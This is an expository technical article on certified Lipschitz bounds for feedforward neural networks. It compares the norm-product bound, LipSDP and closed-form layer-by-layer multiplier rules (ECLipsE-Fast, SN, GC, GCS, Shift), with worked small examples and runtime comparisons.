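# Why the tightest certified Lipschitz bound varies between neural networks, and how to choose one

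## What a Lipschitz certificate proves, and why one network has many

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. A neural network is a function from one list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say) to another (a score for each class), so it has a Lipschitz constant too. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, y,$$

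where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary Euclidean length. For networks of practical size this number is usually out of reach, and researchers compute a certified bound instead: a number that comes with a proof that it is at least the Lipschitz constant. A network has one Lipschitz constant but any number of certified bounds. Some are tight, meaning close to the true value, and others are conservative, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Smaller is better, and the method that gives the smallest bound on one network may not do so on the next.

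### What the number is for

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that for some image the top score is 5 and the runner-up has 3, a margin of 2. The nearest tie lies where the first score has dropped by 1 and the second has risen by 1, which is a distance of $\sqrt 2$ away, or margin$/\sqrt2$ in general. A change of size $r$ in the image moves the scores by at most $L r$. So no change smaller than

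$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the predicted class. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this and use it to certify classifiers against adversarial perturbations, small input changes chosen to cause a mistake. With a certified bound of 10 the radius in the example is 0.14. With a certified bound of 4 it is 0.35. The network behaves identically in both cases, and only the proof has improved.

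The other main use is in control, where a network steers a physical system and its output affects its future input. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the small-gain argument, which treats the network as an unknown block that amplifies differences by at most $L$ and checks that the loop settles for every such block. In a one-dimensional system with $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + f(x_t)$, the gap between two trajectories shrinks at every step if $L < 0.5$. A certified bound of 0.45 therefore proves that trajectories converge, while a bound of 0.6 on the same network is too loose to show this. The test takes little compute even for deep networks because one number stands in for the whole network, but Wang and colleagues warn that this simplification can make it overly conservative.

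Both arguments need an upper bound, but sampling pairs of inputs and recording the largest ratio gives only a lower bound.

### Why nobody computes the constant itself

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore linear on each of many regions of input space, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest amplification on any of them. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

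Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly remains hard even for deep ReLU networks with a single scalar input, according to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), and for one-hidden-layer networks whose output weights are all positive, according to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026). For networks with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any multiplicative factor, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true constant on every network. These are worst-case results, and they leave open how loose a bound is on a trained network.

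### The norm-product bound

The networks in question are feedforward networks, which alternate linear maps with an activation function $\phi$ applied to each neuron separately:

$$x^0 = x, \qquad x^k = \phi(W_k x^{k-1} + b_k)\ \ (k=1,\dots,l), \qquad f(x) = W_{l+1}x^l + b_{l+1}.$$

The $W_k$ are weight matrices, the $b_k$ are bias vectors, and $l$ is the number of hidden layers. A linear map stretches a difference by at most its largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}(W_k)$. If the activation never stretches a difference (if it is 1-Lipschitz), the stretches multiply, and

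$$L \le \prod_{k=1}^{l+1}\sigma_{\max}(W_k).$$

This is the norm-product bound. It takes little computation even for very large networks, but it can be very loose. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it arguably the most popular bound for networks of that size.

Part of the looseness comes from multiplying worst cases that do not occur together. The product is exact only if the direction that layer $k$ stretches most lines up, after the activation, with the direction that layer $k+1$ stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case where these directions are random and independent and each matrix has one dominant singular value. Each activation layer then inflates the norm product by a factor of about $\pi$, so the bound for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers is roughly 100 times too large. They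 present this factor as the best improvement one could hope for, since the directions in a trained network are not independent.

The rest of the looseness comes from the activation. The norm product holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value, which can reverse the sign of a difference. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh cannot, because they are slope-restricted on $[0,1]$, meaning the line between any two points on their graphs has a slope between 0 and 1. The norm product doesn't use this property, and Syed and Hu point to it as the main opportunity for better bounds.

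Some activations, such as GELU and Swish, have slopes outside the interval $[0,1]$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives their Lipschitz constants as about 1.13 and 1.1, respectively. It also corrects the published figure for the sigmoid's steepest slope from 1 to 1/4, so one may divide the norm product of a sigmoid network by 4 for every hidden layer. Standard dot-product self-attention, the central component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so no global certificate of this kind exists for it.

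### From slope restriction to one matrix inequality

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, turns slope restriction into a bound. Take two inputs and write $\Delta$ for the difference between any quantity on the first and the same quantity on the second. Consider one neuron, with $\Delta v$ the difference going into its activation and $\Delta h$ the difference coming out. Slope restriction means that $\Delta h = s\,\Delta v$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1, and this is the same as

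$$\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

Every hidden neuron supplies one such quadratic inequality. Multiply each by a nonnegative weight and add them up. The weights for layer $k$, placed on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda_k$, are the multipliers of that layer, and the sum reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{l} 2\,(\Delta x^k)^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_k\,(W_k\,\Delta x^{k-1} - \Delta x^k) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The biases have cancelled, because only differences appear. Now suppose that for some number $\gamma$ a certain matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. With $B_k$ short for $\Lambda_k W_k$, and for a network with two hidden layers, the condition (in Syed and Hu's form) is

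$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -B_1^{\mathsf T} & 0 & 0\\ -B_1 & 2\Lambda_1 & -B_2^{\mathsf T} & 0\\ 0 & -B_2 & 2\Lambda_2 & -W_3^{\mathsf T}\\ 0 & 0 & -W_3 & \gamma I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

Each further hidden layer adds one block row and one block column of the same pattern, so that with $l$ hidden layers the diagonal runs from $I$ through $2\Lambda_1,\dots,2\Lambda_l$ to $\gamma I$, and the blocks just below it are $-B_1,\dots,-B_l$ and $-W_{l+1}$. The matrix is block-tridiagonal: each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Multiply it on both sides by the stacked vector $(\Delta x^0, \Delta x^1, \dots, \Delta x^l, \Delta f/\gamma)$. The result cannot be negative, and after rearrangement it becomes

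$$\|\Delta x\|^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta f\|^2 \ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{l} 2\,(\Delta x^k)^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_k\,(W_k\,\Delta x^{k-1} - \Delta x^k).$$

The right-hand side is the earlier sum, which is at least zero, so $\|\Delta f\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta x\|$, and $\sqrt\gamma$ is a certified bound.

### Any feasible multipliers prove a bound

That proof works for any nonnegative diagonal multipliers $\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_l$ and any $\gamma$ that together satisfy the matrix inequality. Each such choice is called a feasible point, and it proves that $\sqrt\gamma$ is a valid bound. Solving LipSDP means finding the feasible point with the smallest $\gamma$. Because the unknowns enter the matrix linearly, this is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which general solvers exist.

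The norm product is itself a feasible point. Syed and Hu note that it corresponds to

$$\Lambda_k = \frac{1}{\prod_{m=1}^{k}\sigma_{\max}^2(W_m)}\,I, \qquad \gamma = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{l+1}\sigma_{\max}(W_k)\Big)^2 .$$

So the LipSDP optimum can never exceed the norm product.

A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. It equals $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices have largest singular values $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. For multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ the matrix inequality reduces to

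$$\gamma \ \ge\ \frac12\Big(\frac1{\lambda_1}+\frac1{\lambda_2}\Big) + \frac{1}{4-2(4\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}, \qquad \text{with } 4\lambda_1+\lambda_2 < 2 .$$

| Multipliers $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$ | Smallest $\gamma$ they allow | Certified bound $\sqrt\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.20), those of the norm product | 5.50 | 2.35 |
| (0.39, 0.39) | 12.56 | 3.54 |
| (0.304, 0.304), the best equal pair | 4.33 | 2.08 |
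| (0.25, 0.50), the best pair of all | 4.00 | 2.00 |

All four bounds are valid. The second is looser than the norm product, even though its multipliers are closer to the best equal pair than those in the first row. An equal pair of 0.4 or more gives no bound. The norm product's own multipliers, shown in the first row, support a bound of 2.35, but its formula gives the looser 3.16.

Even with the best multipliers, the certified bound in the example is twice the true Lipschitz constant. The matrix inequality is only a sufficient condition, so its optimum is generally not the Lipschitz constant, a point that *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) repeats from the original LipSDP paper. Slope restriction allows the first neuron to have slope 1 while the second has slope 0, which would give a total slope of 2. In this network both neurons switch on at $x=0$,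 so that combination never occurs. If the second neuron were $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ instead, the combination would occur for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the Lipschitz constant would be exactly 2. The biases do not appear in the matrix, so a LipSDP bound must hold for every choice of them.

The size of the gap on trained networks is less certain than one published result suggests. Fazlyab and colleagues report that their LipSDP bounds almost coincide with the true constant on MNIST digit classifiers. They compared the bounds with the largest singular value of the product $W_{l+1}\cdots W_1$, which they treat as a lower bound on the constant. For a particular ReLU network, it is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input activates every neuron at once. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the largest singular value of the product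 is 2. The MNIST result is therefore good evidence that LipSDP beat the rival methods in the comparison, but weaker evidence that its bounds were close to the true constant.

### One multiplier per neuron, or one per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues offer LipSDP in versions that differ in how much freedom the multipliers have. LipSDP-Neuron gives every hidden neuron its own multiplier, so each $\Lambda_k$ is an arbitrary nonnegative diagonal matrix. LipSDP-Layer allows one number per layer, $\Lambda_k = \lambda_k I$. In the small example the first gives 2.00 and the second 2.08. Every choice open to LipSDP-Layer is also open to LipSDP-Neuron, and the norm product uses one number per layer as well, so for any network

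$$L \ \le\ \text{LipSDP-Neuron} \ \le\ \text{LipSDP-Layer} \ \le\ \text{norm product}.$$

(A third version, LipSDP-Network, adds multipliers for pairs of neurons; *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps to diagonal multipliers because of reported counterexamples to it.)

This ordering would settle the choice of method if solving LipSDP were always affordable. For networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times on a nine-core machine:

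| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 | 27.9 s | 17.9 s |
| 2,000 | 200.9 s | 146.1 s |
| 3,000 | 734.6 s | 473.3 s |

LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long when the network was six times as wide. LipSDP-Layer (last column) has only two unknowns for a single hidden layer, $\lambda_1$ and $\gamma$, but it still needed almost eight minutes at 3,000 neurons. Using fewer multipliers does not shrink the matrix, which still has a row for every input, hidden neuron and output, and the solver has to keep the whole matrix positive semidefinite.

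Depth enlarges the matrix in the same way, and Wang and colleagues say that both time and memory are obstacles for deep networks. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons by splitting it into five-layer pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the results. This took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying brings back some of the norm product's weakness, since the worst cases of neighbouring pieces need not occur together.

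A feasible point can also be computed without a solver. The norm product's multipliers come from a formula, as do those of ECLipsE-Fast and the other closed-form rules, which compute each layer's multipliers from the layers before it.

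## How closed-form rules build a bound layer by layer

A closed-form rule works through the LipSDP matrix one layer at a time. It sets the multipliers of the first hidden layer by a formula, captures their effect in a matrix no larger than that layer, and uses this matrix to set the multipliers of the second layer. It repeats this for each later layer, and at the output layer the last of these matrices gives the certified bound.

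### Splitting the large inequality

The tool is the Schur complement, which amounts to completing the square with matrices. Take a symmetric matrix made of four blocks, where the block $A$ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are above zero). For any vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}^{\mathsf T}\begin{pmatrix}A & B^{\mathsf T}\\ B & D\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix} = (u+A^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}v)^{\mathsf T}A\,(u+A^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}v) + v^{\mathsf T}(D-BA^{-1}B^{\mathsf T})\,v .$$

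The first term on the right is never negative, and for every $v$ there is a $u$ that makes it zero. So the large matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when the smaller matrix $D-BA^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}$ is.

Now let $A$ be the identity block in the top left corner of the LipSDP matrix. Its only neighbour on the diagonal is $2\Lambda_1$, so the subtraction changes $2\Lambda_1$ and leaves everything else alone. With two hidden layers, what remains is

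$$\begin{pmatrix} M_2 & -W_2^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_2 & 0\\ -\Lambda_2W_2 & 2\Lambda_2 & -W_3^{\mathsf T}\\ 0 & -W_3 & \gamma I\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0, \qquad M_2 = 2\Lambda_1-\Lambda_1W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_1 .$$

The matrix has the same pattern as before, with $M_2$ where the identity used to be, and the same step removes $M_2$ in turn. For any number of hidden layers the procedure is

$$M_1 = I,\qquad \Gamma_k = W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^{\mathsf T},\qquad M_{k+1} = 2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k\Gamma_k\Lambda_k \succ 0 \quad (k=1,\dots,l).$$

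Here $\succ 0$ means positive definite. $M_k$ is the recursion matrix and $\Gamma_k$ the layer matrix of layer $k$. After the last hidden layer only $\gamma I - W_{l+1}M_{l+1}^{-1}W_{l+1}^{\mathsf T}\succeq 0$ is left, and the smallest $\gamma$ that satisfies it gives the bound

$$L \ \le\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\max}\big(W_{l+1}M_{l+1}^{-1}W_{l+1}^{\mathsf T}\big)} .$$

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) introduced this split for Lipschitz bounds in *ECLipsE*, using a lemma from earlier work on controllers for chains of connected systems. They proved that the strict form of the large inequality holds if and only if all the small ones do, so the split itself doesn't loosen the bound. If someone searched over all multipliers at once and evaluated each choice with the recursion, the best result would be the LipSDP-Neuron bound. If a closed-form rule gives a looser bound, it is because the rule fixes $\Lambda_1$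 before accounting for the later layers.

The recursion matrices have a concrete meaning. Running the completed square through the first $k$ layers shows that, for any two inputs,

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 \ \ge\ (\Delta x^k)^{\mathsf T}M_{k+1}\,\Delta x^k .$$

If two inputs are at most 1 apart, the difference between their activations in layer $k$ must lie inside an ellipsoid defined by $M_{k+1}$, and a larger $M_{k+1}$ means a smaller ellipsoid. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) therefore calls what ECLipsE computes "layer-wise metrics". The next weight matrix stretches the ellipsoid, and the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma_{k+1}$ is the squared length of the longest difference this can produce.

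The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the previous section is small enough to run in full. Its weights are $W_1=(2,1)^{\mathsf T}$ and $W_2=(1,-1)$. With both multipliers at 0.2,

$$\Gamma_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2 = 0.4\,I-0.04\,\Gamma_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.24&-0.08\\-0.08&0.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2M_2^{-1}W_2^{\mathsf T}=5.5,$$

which gives the same bound of 2.35 as the large matrix did.

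### The same recursion in three notations

Formulas for the same method differ by a factor of 2 between papers. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) weight the slope inequality of a neuron as $\lambda\,\Delta h(\Delta v-\Delta h)$, while Syed and Hu use $2\lambda\,\Delta h(\Delta v-\Delta h)$, as this report does. Xu and Sivaranjani's multipliers are therefore twice the corresponding ones in Syed and Hu. Substituting $2\Lambda_k$ for $\Lambda_k$ in the first column of the following table gives the second column.

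| | Xu and Sivaranjani | Syed and Hu | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $M_0=I$ | $M_1=I$ | $\Xi_1=-I$ |
| Update | $M_k=\Lambda_k-\tfrac14\Lambda_k\Gamma_k\Lambda_k$ | $M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k\Gamma_k\Lambda_k$ | $\Xi_{k+1}=-2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_k\Xi_k^{-1}W_k^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_k$ |
| ECLipsE-Fast multiplier | $2/\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$ | $1/\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$ | $1/\sigma_{\max}(W_k\Xi_k^{-1}W_k^{\mathsf T})$ |
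| Squared bound | $1/F$ | $\gamma$ | $L$ |

The recursion matrices are the same, except that an index in the first column is shifted by one and the sign in the last column is reversed. In Syed and Hu, $l$ counts only the hidden layers, while in the 2024 paper it also includes the output layer.

Mixing the conventions by using the multiplier $2/\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$ in Syed and Hu's update makes $M_{k+1}$ singular, so the next step cannot invert it. The opposite mistake, using $1/\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$ in the 2024 update, is harder to notice because it still produces a valid bound, though not the ECLipsE-Fast bound.

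For the last step, Xu and Sivaranjani write the squared bound as $\sigma_{\max}(W^{\mathsf T}W M^{-1})$, where $W$ is the output weight matrix and $M$ is the last recursion matrix. This product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W M^{-1}W^{\mathsf T}$, but it is not symmetric, so its largest singular value can exceed its largest eigenvalue. In the small example, the largest eigenvalue is 5.50 and the largest singular value is 5.70, so a program that computes the singular value as written reports a bound of 2.39, although the multipliers guarantee 2.35. The larger bound is still valid, but using the symmetric form $W M^{-1}W^{\mathsf T}$ gives the tighter one.

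### What each layer's multipliers must satisfy

Suppose every multiplier is above zero, so that $\Lambda_k$ has an inverse. Then $M_{k+1}=\Lambda_k(2\Lambda_k^{-1}-\Gamma_k)\Lambda_k$, and it is positive definite exactly when

$$\Lambda_k^{-1}\ \succ\ \tfrac12\,\Gamma_k ,$$

meaning that $\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ is positive definite. Syed and Hu reduce the whole problem to this condition. The matrix on the right is known by the time the recursion reaches layer $k$, the one on the left must be diagonal, and any diagonal matrix that exceeds $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ will do. Each closed-form rule is one way to find such a matrix.

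A hidden layer with two inputs and two neurons will serve to compare them:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma_1=W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $\Gamma_1$ are $3\pm\sqrt5$, or 5.236 and 0.764. For multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ the condition says that $1/\lambda_1$ exceeds 2, that $1/\lambda_2$ exceeds 1, and that

$$\Big(\frac1{\lambda_1}-2\Big)\Big(\frac1{\lambda_2}-1\Big)>1 .$$

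*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) shows that the $i$-th diagonal entry of the layer matrix $\Gamma_k$ is the square of a certified bound for neuron $i$ alone, from the network's input to the value entering its activation. In the example, the first neuron receives $2x_1$, which changes by at most 2 per unit of input, and the second receives $x_1+x_2$, which changes by at most $\sqrt2$. The diagonal entries are therefore 4 and 2. The off-diagonal entries measure how much the neurons respond to the same input directions.

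The diagonal also limits each multiplier separately, since feasibility requires $\Lambda_k(i,i) < 2/\Gamma_k(i,i)$ for each neuron $i$. A neuron that is very sensitive to the input can therefore have only a small multiplier. The off-diagonal entries determine how much further below this limit the multipliers have to stay, and the rules differ in how they account for those entries.

### The norm product and ECLipsE-Fast

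The recursion shows why the norm product's multipliers, $\lambda_k=1/\prod_{m\le k}\sigma_{\max}^2(W_m)$ for every neuron in layer $k$, are feasible. Suppose $M_k\succeq\lambda_{k-1}I$, with $\lambda_0=1$ so that this holds for $M_1$. Inverting it gives $\Gamma_k\preceq(\sigma_{\max}^2(W_k)/\lambda_{k-1})\,I=(1/\lambda_k)\,I$, and therefore

$$M_{k+1}=2\lambda_kI-\lambda_k^2\Gamma_k\ \succeq\ \lambda_kI ,$$

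so the argument repeats at the next layer. The norm-product formula uses only the right-hand side. In geometric terms it replaces the ellipsoid at every layer by a ball that contains it, and whatever the ellipsoid recorded about directions is lost.

ECLipsE-Fast keeps the ellipsoid. Its rule is

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)}\,I ,$$

and it is feasible because $\Gamma_k\preceq\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)I$, which leaves a factor of 2 to spare. Xu and Sivaranjani chose this number because, among equal multipliers, it makes the smallest eigenvalue of $M_{k+1}$ as large as possible. The ellipsoid's longest axis is then as short as equal multipliers allow. They say that they deliberately leave the next weight matrix out of this step in exchange for a closed form. Their slower method, ECLipsE, includes it and solves a small semidefinite program at each layer.

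For the first hidden layer, $\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_1)=\sigma_{\max}^2(W_1)$, so ECLipsE-Fast and the norm product give the same multipliers. In the example, each neuron's multiplier is $1/5.236=0.191$. From the second hidden layer on, only ECLipsE-Fast's multipliers depend on the actual $M_k$.

### SN: a free constant in front

The factor of 2 that ECLipsE-Fast leaves unused suggests a more general rule. Syed and Hu's ECLipsE-SN (for spectral norm, another name for the largest singular value) is

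$$\Lambda_k=\frac{c_k}{\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)}\,I,\qquad 0<c_k<2 .$$

Setting $c_k=1$ in every layer gives ECLipsE-Fast. The norm product's multipliers also fit the formula, with $c_1=1$ and $c_k \le 1$ in later layers.

To see what the constant does, write $\sigma$ for the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma_k$ and $g$ for any of its eigenvalues. In the corresponding direction, $M_{k+1}$ has the eigenvalue

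$$\frac{c}{\sigma}\Big(2-\frac{c\,g}{\sigma}\Big).$$

For $g=\sigma$ this is $c(2-c)/\sigma$, which peaks at $c=1$ and falls to zero at $c=2$. For $g$ near zero it is about $2c/\sigma$, which keeps increasing up to $c=2$. Raising $c$ above 1 therefore lengthens the ellipsoid's longest axis and shortens its shortest ones. Whether that helps depends on which directions the next weight matrix amplifies.

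The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has $\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_1)=5$, so setting both multipliers to 0.304, the best equal values, corresponds to $c=1.52$. Setting both to 0.4, which gives no bound, corresponds to $c=2$.

SN always gives every neuron in a layer the same multiplier, so even with the best constants its bound cannot be tighter than LipSDP-Layer's. The other three rules give each neuron its own multiplier.

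### GC: row sums instead of a singular value

Gershgorin's theorem, published in 1931, locates the eigenvalues of a matrix from its entries alone. Draw a disc for each row, centred at the diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one disc. The proof takes an eigenvector $x$ of the matrix $A$, with eigenvalue $\mu$, and looks at the row $i$ where $|x_i|$ is largest. That row of the eigenvalue equation says

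$$(\mu-A_{ii})\,x_i=\sum_{j\ne i}A_{ij}x_j .$$

No $|x_j|$ exceeds $|x_i|$, so dividing by $x_i$ leaves $|\mu-A_{ii}|\le\sum_{j\ne i}|A_{ij}|$.

The matrix of interest is $\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12\Gamma_k$. (Syed and Hu's text omits the $\tfrac12$ at this point, but their formulas include it.) If each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values in the rest of its row, every disc lies to the right of zero and the matrix is positive definite. This happens when $\Lambda_k^{-1}(i,i)>\tfrac12\sum_j|\Gamma_k(i,j)|$, where the sum runs over the whole row because the diagonal entries of $\Gamma_k$ are never negative. The rule, ECLipsE-GC (for Gershgorin circle), is

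$$\Lambda_k(i,i)=\frac{c_k}{\sum_j|\Gamma_k(i,j)|},\qquad 0<c_k<2 .$$

The rows of $\Gamma_1$ in the example sum to 6 and 4, so with $c=1$ the multipliers are $1/6$ and $1/4$. ECLipsE-Fast's 0.191 lies between them.

If a row sum is zero, the neuron has no incoming weights and its output is constant. Syed and Hu allow any positive multiplier in this case. A very large one is sensible because it removes the neuron from the calculations for later layers.

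The upper limit of 2 on $c$ is stricter than necessary for some layers. If $\Gamma_k$ has no negative entries, $c=2$ makes $\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ singular, because multiplying this matrix by the all-ones vector gives zero. If the entries have mixed signs, the row sums may overstate how strongly the neurons act together, and values of $c$ somewhat above 2 can still satisfy the condition. Gershgorin's theorem doesn't guarantee the condition for those values, so anyone who uses one has to check the eigenvalues directly.

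### GCS: row sums after rescaling

Gershgorin's discs depend on the units in which one measures each coordinate, but the eigenvalues do not. Let $Q$ be a diagonal matrix with positive entries $q_i$. Then $Q^{-1}(\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12\Gamma_k)Q$ has the same eigenvalues as $\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12\Gamma_k$, and since diagonal matrices commute, the scaling affects only the off-diagonal entries of $\Gamma_k$. Applying the theorem to the rescaled matrix gives ECLipsE-GCS, where the S stands for scaling:

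$$\Lambda_k(i,i)=\frac{c_k}{\frac1{q_i}\sum_j q_j|\Gamma_k(i,j)|},\qquad 0<c_k<2 .$$

GC is the case where all the $q_i$ are equal. Syed and Hu suggest $q_i=\Gamma_k(i,i)$, with a small positive number in place of any zero. By the result of Xu and Sivaranjani on the diagonal, this weights each neuron by its squared sensitivity to the input. For the example $q=(4,2)$, and the scaled row sums are

$$\tfrac14(4\cdot4+2\cdot2)=5,\qquad \tfrac12(4\cdot2+2\cdot2)=6 .$$

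With $c=1$ the multipliers are $1/5$ and $1/6$, so GCS gives the more sensitive first neuron the larger multiplier, whereas GC gave it the smaller one.

The diagonal is a convenient choice of scale, but not necessarily the best one. If $\Gamma_k$ has only positive entries, taking $q$ to be the eigenvector for its largest eigenvalue makes every scaled row sum equal to $\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$, so GCS becomes SN. In the example, this eigenvector has entries in the ratio 1.62 to 1, between GC's 1 to 1 and the diagonal's 2 to 1. The three rules are therefore the same formula with different scales, at least when the layer matrix has only positive entries.

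### Shift: subtract the diagonal first

SN covers the whole of $\Gamma_k$ with a multiple of the identity, although the diagonal of $\Gamma_k$ is already diagonal and needs no covering. Syed and Hu's ECLipsE-Shift takes it out first. For any diagonal matrix $T_k$, subtracting $T_k$ from both sides turns the condition into $\Lambda_k^{-1}-T_k\succ\tfrac12\Gamma_k-T_k$. Covering only the right-hand side with a multiple of the identity gives

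$$\Lambda_k(i,i)=\frac{1}{T_k(i,i)+c_k\,\sigma_{\max}(\tfrac12\Gamma_k-T_k)},\qquad c_k>1 .$$

The natural choice for $T_k$ is the diagonal of $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$. That is exactly the least that $\Lambda_k^{-1}$ must exceed neuron by neuron, and the second term adds the same margin for every neuron to cover their interaction. In the example,

$$T_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12\Gamma_1-T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

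and the remainder has a largest singular value of 1. With $c=1.7$, the value that Syed and Hu used for their MNIST networks, the inverse multipliers are 3.7 and 2.7, so the multipliers are 0.270 and 0.370.

A larger $c$ makes the multipliers larger in SN, GC and GCS, which brings them closer to the limit of feasibility, but makes them smaller in Shift, which moves them away from it. The same value of $c$ therefore has different effects in different rules.

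As stated, Shift fails when $\Gamma_k$ is diagonal. The remainder is then zero, $\Lambda_k^{-1}$ equals $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ instead of exceeding it, and $M_{k+1}$ is the zero matrix for any $c$. This happens in any hidden layer with a single neuron, and in a first layer whose rows are orthogonal. An implementation can add a small positive number to the denominator, but $M_{k+1}$ is then still close to zero, which makes the bound very large. Nearly diagonal layer matrices also lead to very large bounds unless $c$ is well above 1.

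For a diagonal layer matrix, the other per-neuron rules are the obvious choice, because GC and GCS with $c=1$ both reduce to $1/\Gamma_k(i,i)$, which makes every diagonal entry of $M_{k+1}$ as large as possible.

Syed and Hu point out that new rules can be made by interpolating between the inverse multipliers of two existing ones, which stays feasible because the condition is linear in $\Lambda_k^{-1}$. Halfway between GC and GCS, for instance, the example layer has inverse multipliers of 5.5 and 5. The recursion also allows the rule and the constant to differ between layers.

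### Activations with other slopes

All these formulas assume activation slopes between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's steepest slope is $1/4$, so four times the sigmoid meets this condition. One can use that function as the activation and divide the next weight matrix by 4, which lowers the bound from any of the rules, and the norm product, by a factor of 4 per hidden layer.

A lower slope limit above zero is harder to use. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero, has slopes between that constant and 1. The rules remain valid for it but ignore the lower limit. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extend the exact split to arbitrary slope limits, with a separate interval for each neuron. The matrix that the recursion inverts at layer $k$ then contains the multipliers of layer $k$ itself, so the simple formula no longer applies. Their closed-form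 version avoids this problem by widening each interval until one end is zero, which loosens the bound somewhat. It does not cover neurons whose slopes can be both positive and negative.

### What the rules cost

For a network with $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity of LipSDP as order $n^4m^4$ and that of ECLipsE-Fast as order $nm^3$. They timed both methods on a laptop, using random networks with 100 neurons per layer. With 20 layers, ECLipsE-Fast took 0.07 seconds, LipSDP-Layer 210 seconds and LipSDP-Neuron 789 seconds. With 100 layers, ECLipsE-Fast took 0.19 seconds, and neither version of LipSDP finished within 15 minutes. The running time of ECLipsE-Fast grows faster with width than with depth. At 50 layers, going from 500 to 1,000 neurons per layer raised it from 3.7 to 15.6 seconds.

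Wang and colleagues note that memory use hardly depends on depth, because the procedure needs only the current layer's matrices and can discard the earlier ones.

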